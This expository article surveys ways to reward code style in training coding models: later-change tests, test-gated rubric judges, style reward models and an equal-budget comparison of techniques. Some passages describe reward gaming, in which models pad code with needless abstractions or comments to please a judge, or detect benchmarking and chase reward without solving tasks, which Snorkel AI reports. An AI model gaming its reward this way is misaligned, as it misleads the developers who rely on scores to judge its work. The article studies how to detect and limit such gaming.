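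The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the trial, a developer supervised the assistant and the next developer made one round of changes to one application, while the projects that adopted Cursor accumulated changes over months. The trial gives stronger evidence about cause and effect, but little about agents that work alone or faults that build up slowly.

### Could later tests serve as a reward?

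Some benchmarks already measure how maintainable code is by testing whether later changes to it work. *SWE-CI* defines maintainability as functional correctness on future modifications. An agent makes a series of changes to a project, and the benchmark treats the agent's pass rate in the later stages as evidence about its early decisions. MaintainBench, which accompanies a system called MaintainCoder, changes the requirements of programming-contest problems and tests whether the modified programs are correct, and it also records static metrics.

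*SWE-CI* and MaintainBench both have weaknesses as measures of style. Late pass rates in a benchmark like *SWE-CI* combine the effects of structure, earlier mistakes and the difficulty of the later tasks. MaintainBench modifies each program only once, so, as Orlanski and colleagues point out, decay can't build up over several rounds. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) is more targeted, with 21 C++ tasks that check for code that works now but will be harder to extend, test or reason about later.

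To turn later tests into a training reward for style, a developer would need to remove the effect of ordinary mistakes. The developer could score only the attempts that pass all the current tests, then have the same agent make the same set of later changes to each one. An attempt's reward would be the share of later changes that succeeded. For the interval function, one change could be the new rule about touching meetings.

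This would take a lot of compute. If eight attempts each faced ten later changes, every training problem would require 80 extra agent runs. The scores would also be noisy. With success rates of 95% for version A and 90% for version B, version A would score higher on ten changes only about 48% of the time, version B would do so about 18% of the time, and the rest would be ties. Averaging over many problems can make a noisy reward usable for training, but it multiplies the number of runs again.

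The work each change takes might be a more sensitive measure than success. But when agents in SWE-Maintain solved a task from both starting points, they used a median of only about 3% more tokens on their own code. In SlopCodeBench, the cost of the next checkpoint correlated at 0.50 with the program's length and 0.17 with its erosion, so a reward for cheap changes might mostly favour short programs.

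A model could also game this reward. If it could predict the later changes, it might prepare for them by adding settings and abstractions that most projects would never need. The `MergeStrategy` interface from an earlier example would make it easy to add a rule about touching meetings, but it would still be worse than version A for a project that never changed the rule.

The flaws that slow down an agent may also differ from those that bother a person. An agent that always searches for duplicates before editing would rarely fail on version B, so the reward would include little or no penalty for the duplicate loop. A maintainer reading the code might still reject it. Chapados and colleagues acknowledge that human ideas of clean code may not apply to agents.

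For now, tests of later changes are more useful for evaluating a finished model than for scoring every attempt in training. An evaluation can run the same later tasks many times and average the results. It can also use long sequences of changes to large projects, where poor structure is most likely to cause failures. These sequences are too slow and expensive to run thousands of times during training.

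## Rubrics, model judges and other attempts to give style a signal

Tests of later changes are too slow to score every attempt in training, and linters cover only part of style. Some developers therefore use model judges, which can read a program in seconds. A judge grades each program against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and training rewards high grades. Other methods don't change the model's weights and instead try to improve its code with written conventions, examples or a second model's review.

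### How a rubric becomes a reward

A typical system works like this:

1. An expert or a model writes the criteria for a task and gives each one a weight.
2. The model in training makes several attempts at the task.
3. The system runs the tests. Any attempt that fails gets a reward of zero, so the tests act as a *gate*.
4. A model judge reads each remaining attempt and decides which criteria it meets.
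5. The system adds up the weights of those criteria and turns the total into a reward.

*CODESKILL* (2026) uses a simpler version to grade reusable instructions for coding agents, dividing the number of "yes" answers by the number of questions. Topics with more questions therefore count for more.

The criteria have to be specific. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), rubric writers may use only criteria that separate otherwise similar attempts, and they may not use vague terms such as "best practice" unless the criterion defines what evidence counts. For the interval function, "handles errors well" is too vague, but a judge can check whether a handler hides errors by returning a default value.

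Here is a possible rubric for the function:

| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic appears twice | 3 | Yes | No |
| Names describe what they refer to | 2 | Yes | No |
| No handler hides an error by returning a default | 2 | Yes | No |
| The function uses every variable it assigns | 1 | Yes | No |
| The function has type annotations | 1 | No | No |
| The layout follows Python's conventions | 1 | Yes | Yes |

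Version A meets criteria worth 9 of the 10 points, so its rubric score is 0.9. Version B scores 0.1. Suppose the reward is

reward = 0 if any test fails, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × rubric score

Now consider a third program:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals: list[list[float]]) -> list[list[float]]:
    return []
```

This stub repeats nothing, hides no errors and has type annotations, so it meets every criterion.

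| Program | Passes the tests | Rubric score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Version B | Yes | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Stub | No | 1.0 | 0 |

On the rubric alone, the stub would beat version A. The gate puts it last.

In an earlier example, eight attempts at the function included one like version A, four like version B and three failures. With tests as the only reward, GRPO gave all five working programs an advantage of +0.775. With the new reward, version A gets +1.68, each version B gets +0.47 and each failure gets −1.19. The rubric also still provides a signal after the model has learned to pass the tests. If all eight attempts pass and only one resembles version A, that attempt gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whereas the tests alone would give them all zero.

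The same arithmetic magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight attempts are identical to version A, but the judge wrongly fails one of them, on unused variables in some groups and on layout in others. The failed attempt gets −2.65, even if it loses only one point. Such mistakes mostly cancel out over many groups if they are random, but not if the judge makes the same one every time.

Kadam notes that a program written to handle only the test cases counts as correct under this gate, yet is impossible to maintain. Most designs still keep some form of gate. For example, Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests.

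Senior SWE-Bench, which appears on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, reports two solve rates. The basic rate counts runs that pass every test. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that also pass a rubric, checks for bloat and codebase practice, and a comparison with an expert's solution. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a higher basic rate than GLM-5.2 (44.2% against 35.8%) but a lower tasteful rate (14.7% against 17.9%).

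### Who trains on rubrics?

An early commercial example is SWE-1.5, a coding model that Cognition released in October 2025. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) says the company worked with senior engineers and open-source maintainers to teach the model to write maintainable code, with less verbose output and fewer unnecessary exception handlers. According to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*, the training combined ordinary tests, rubrics and grading by agents. But the coding benchmark in Cognition's announcement was SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests to check whether patches solve the problem and does not measure whether the code is cleaner.

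Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the company's own account of its product, describes a similar effort for its model Lumen Outpost. The reward falls if a working solution adds needless complexity, leaves dead code or departs from the conventions of the surrounding code. Cosine also penalises new logic where an existing internal function would do. That would cover an agent that writes its own interval-merging function in a project that already has `ranges.merge`, a kind of duplication that is very hard to catch with a linter rule.

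In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the main reward comes from the task's unit tests, and the rubric mostly covers how the agent works. One criterion penalises an agent for not running the relevant existing tests after a fix. Another penalises putting a long Python script inside a single shell command, partly because such commands are hard to read and debug. Readability is a kind of style, but this criterion doesn't affect the code that the agent delivers.

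The judge in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) filters training tasks rather than grading solutions. It removes tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. This makes test results a more reliable reward, so the judge mainly helps with correctness. Correctness is also what laboratories emphasize when they present new models. Kadam found that the coding benchmarks they reported most often at the leading launches of 2026 were Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which both measure it.

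Writing rubrics is a major obstacle. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours or more, including its tests. At that rate, the 27,000 problems in Jiang and colleagues' training set would take more than a million hours. Expert rubrics also need checking. According to Lu and colleagues, the checks for FrontierCode included adversarial tests, calibration and a manual review of every task.

Models can write rubrics much more cheaply. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a repository and writes a checklist for each task. A judge then scores patches against the checklist without running any code. Scale AI, where the work was done, reports that on SWE-bench Verified, 54.2% of the system's choices were correct when it chose among 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at least 3.5 percentage points more than with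 other selection methods. Given one patch that passed the hidden tests and one that failed, the judge scored the passing patch higher about 89% of the time. Performance fell considerably when the agent wrote the checklist without exploring the repository.

Because the hidden tests were independent of the judge, this is good evidence that rubrics can help select correct patches. It is much weaker evidence about style. A checklist based on the repository could include the project's conventions, but hidden tests can't show whether the chosen patches followed them.

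### Learning style from old commits

A developer can train a reward model, as Zhu and colleagues did to judge correctness, instead of asking a general-purpose model to apply a rubric. This is still uncommon for style. Only five of the 628 studies in Kadam's review used a reward model to train for readability or maintainability.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, one better than the other. Many pairs come from GitHub commits, with the code after the change treated as the better version. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. The reward models usually receive a short instruction specifying which of these to judge.

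If the reward model gives two programs scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, it estimates the probability that the first is better as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Scores of 2.0 for version A and 0.5 for version B would mean an 82% chance that A is better. Training adjusts the scores so that the better program in each pair gets a higher probability. The table shows how often five reward models picked the better program on the benchmark that accompanies *Themis*:

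| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.27% | 87.59% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.69% | 75.45% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.25% | 75.05% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.42% | 73.45% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.67% | 46.36% |

Themis is much better than the others at judging style, but the comparison favours it. More than 90% of the roughly 1,500 style pairs came from the same process that supplied much of its training data, though from different repositories and later dates. People also wrote all the code in these pairs, so the result may not hold for faults typical of model-written code.

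Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. Skywork and CodeScaler have almost the same accuracy on correctness in the table. But when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Skywork, it solved an average of 29.3% of problems, compared with 38.6% when trained with their own CodeScaler and 37.0% with ordinary tests. On a larger set of problems, training with Skywork eventually collapsed. CodeScaler had learned from code written by a model during training, and the system gave broken code a reward of zero. A reward model for style could likewise do well on old commits but fail on the unusual programs a model writes during training.

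Some published gains were measured by the same judge that supplied the training signal. Kadam cites CodeUltraFeedback, where GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and graded the results. A higher score there shows that the model learned to write code that GPT-3.5 rates highly, but people may rate that code differently.

### Conventions, examples, reviewers and refactoring

Written instructions are the easiest way to influence a model's style. Bohr tested their effect and how long it lasts in an experiment with a small data tool. Example functions and instructions to write minimal code each shortened the first version of the program, and using both shortened it the most. When Bohr then asked for the same enhancement to every program, those written from examples alone grew substantially, while those written with instructions stayed compact. But the instructions also led to less documentation,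 and the proportion of defensive code rose even though they discouraged defensive checks, perhaps because everything else had shrunk.

Asking for several qualities at once works less well. Kadam cites RACE, a benchmark that adds quality requirements to programming tasks, where almost no model wrote correct code that met five requirements at once. In another study Kadam cites, telling the model to act as a developer who cares about maintainability reduced Pylint warnings but slightly lowered correctness, while adding example solutions raised correctness but increased warnings.

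Examples from the project can show a model which functions already exist. Kadam cites a study of GPT-3.5 in which the model reused none of the project's functions and wrote redundant new ones unless the system retrieved relevant code for it. But on the benchmark CodeRAG-Bench, models sometimes copied too much, duplicating functions from the retrieved code and making their programs more complicated than necessary.

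A team can also have a second model review the code, or have an agent refactor it once it works. Refactoring is risky because the agent may change what the program does. Kadam cites one benchmark on which at most 70% of agents' valid refactoring attempts preserved the program's behaviour, and another on which a Codex agent succeeded at only 39.4% of refactorings that combined several changes. Repeatedly asking a model to improve code can also make it less secure. In a study of ten secure programs, critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds of revision by GPT-4o.

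### Kadam's equal-budget comparison

Reviewers and refactoring passes use extra model calls, so they should be compared with other uses of the same calls. In October 2026, Kadam, who works at the software company Cerby, compared ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. Each technique had a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task.

The reference was best-of-n sampling. The system draws several programs, discards those that fail the examples in the task description, and keeps the program with the lowest weighted total of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a security tool). Kadam then measured readability and maintainability in several ways:

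- SonarQube counted maintainability issues. These counts include reports from the tools that rank the samples.
- Cognitive Complexity measured branching and nesting.
- Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rated the code from 1 to 5, with a correction for length.
- Kadam and a colleague rated samples of the code without knowing which technique had produced it.

The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B with four calls, except in the first row, which is a single attempt. The judge here is Claude Opus 5.5.

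| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
| Planning before coding | 23.6 | 9.0 | 4.03 |
| Analyser feedback loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Model revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Reviewer agent | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Retrieved style guide and examples | 20.1 | 8.6 | 4.16 |
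| Best-of-n sampling | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 |
| Training on preferred pairs | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

Every technique seems to help when compared with a single attempt, but most of the gains disappear when the comparison is with best-of-n. Across the four models, Kadam compared each technique with best-of-n 16 times on measures that the ranking didn't use, including tests of security. Best-of-n matched or beat instructions, planning, self-revision, the reviewer agent and retrieval in 13 to 16 of the comparisons for each.

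With a single call, the quality instruction raised the number of issues on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, but the extra length doesn't explain the increase, because the count is per line. The instruction looks useful in the table only because its row combines it with sampling four programs and ranking them.

Code from the analyser feedback loop had about half as many issues as code from best-of-n, but the model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated it lower for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. For three of the four, the judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt. Human raters also scored the loop's code lower than best-of-n's, by 0.14 points, but the margin of error was about 0.26, so their ratings don't confirm the judge's preference.

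Reinforcement learning had a similar result. The reward required a program to pass the tests and have no analyser findings. On Gemma 4 31B, it left a third fewer issues than best-of-n, but the judge's score rose by only 0.03. The judge's score is the better test of whether style improved, because the judge was independent of the reward, while the issue count overlaps with it.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, 15 of them for readability and maintainability and the rest for security or efficiency. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error. On theirs, 22 did worse and 43 were too close to call. Chance would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. By the looser standard of beating a single attempt, 51 of the 66 succeeded, so most authors could honestly report a gain if they used that baseline.

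### How far the comparison can be trusted

The paper has a single author, and colleagues at the same company checked the ratings and the literature review. Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 records for the review and extracted the data from the studies. It was also one of the judges and one of the models tested. Kadam reviewed the model's decisions, and a second person checked samples of them, agreeing with 91.4% of the initial screening decisions and 80.1% of the later ones. Screening errors could affect which 66 techniques entered the comparison, but they don't affect the measurements of the ten main ones.

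Other limits matter more for style. The maintainability tasks already stated a quality requirement, even for the single attempt, so the experiment shows only that adding a general instruction to such a prompt doesn't help. Most of the tasks were short Python functions, where a model has no project conventions to follow and a reviewer has little structure to criticise. Kadam also measured quality on all the programs, including those that didn't work. Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal computing, since a review may be much shorter than a program.

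Kadam's team also ran the 66 techniques on only one medium-sized model. They could check 52 of their implementations against published results, and 48 came within 5%. So the comparison is strong evidence against accepting a technique just for beating a single attempt, but weaker evidence about what a good reviewer could achieve in a large codebase.

### The case for better judges

Optimists can argue that a style signal needs only a good enough judge, and that judges are improving along with other models. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that larger verifiers benefited more from longer reasoning. Raising a 14-billion-parameter verifier's reasoning limit during training from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased its accuracy from 73.2% to 88.0%, and from 58.1% to 83.7% on programs that the researchers had altered to exploit known biases of judges. Those verifiers judged correctness, where tests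 can supply the right answer, but a judge that is harder to fool about correctness may also be harder to fool about style.

Judges may also be closer to human performance than early results suggested. Kadam found that Claude Opus 5.5's ratings of short programs correlated at 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other. A judge doesn't need to be perfect, because random errors cancel out over many attempts and a rubric replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones. Judges that explore the repository could also assess whether code fits the project.

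Larger reward models aren't necessarily much better judges of style. On readability and maintainability, *Themis*'s models scored 84.5% with 4 billion parameters, 87.3% with 14 billion and only 87.6% with 32 billion. This may be because some of the pairs they still get wrong have no clear right answer. If so, improving the models would require better examples of good style, which take human effort to collect.

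### The case that models will game them

The opposing argument is that a judge's systematic errors matter more than its average accuracy. If a judge slightly prefers programs with more comments, the most heavily commented of several otherwise equal attempts wins every time, and training makes the model add more comments. Version B could gain points from a comment saying that its exception handler protects against bad data, even though the handler still shows a free day when the calendar fails.

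One precedent comes from the research on human preferences that Kadam cites, where a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Another comes from static analysis, where people rejected 55% of the revisions they reviewed, all of which had satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

More capable models may also be better at finding such weaknesses. Snorkel AI reports growing evidence from Senior SWE-Bench that newer models detect when they are being benchmarked and look for ways to get the reward without solving the task as intended. A stronger judge might catch these attempts, but it would often be closely related to the model it grades and could miss the same problems.

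A judge's usefulness as a source of reward depends largely on whether developers can find its systematic errors before the model learns to exploit them. They can check for these errors by evaluating the trained model with a different judge and with people. Kadam recommends combining an independent measure with a correctness gate, but found that few studies do both. Human evaluation can be small. Robeyns and Aitchison used 159 comparisons to show that reviewers preferred the code of a model trained with a linter reward. A similar comparison for a rubric reward would test whether the model had learned better style or only how to score well with its judge.
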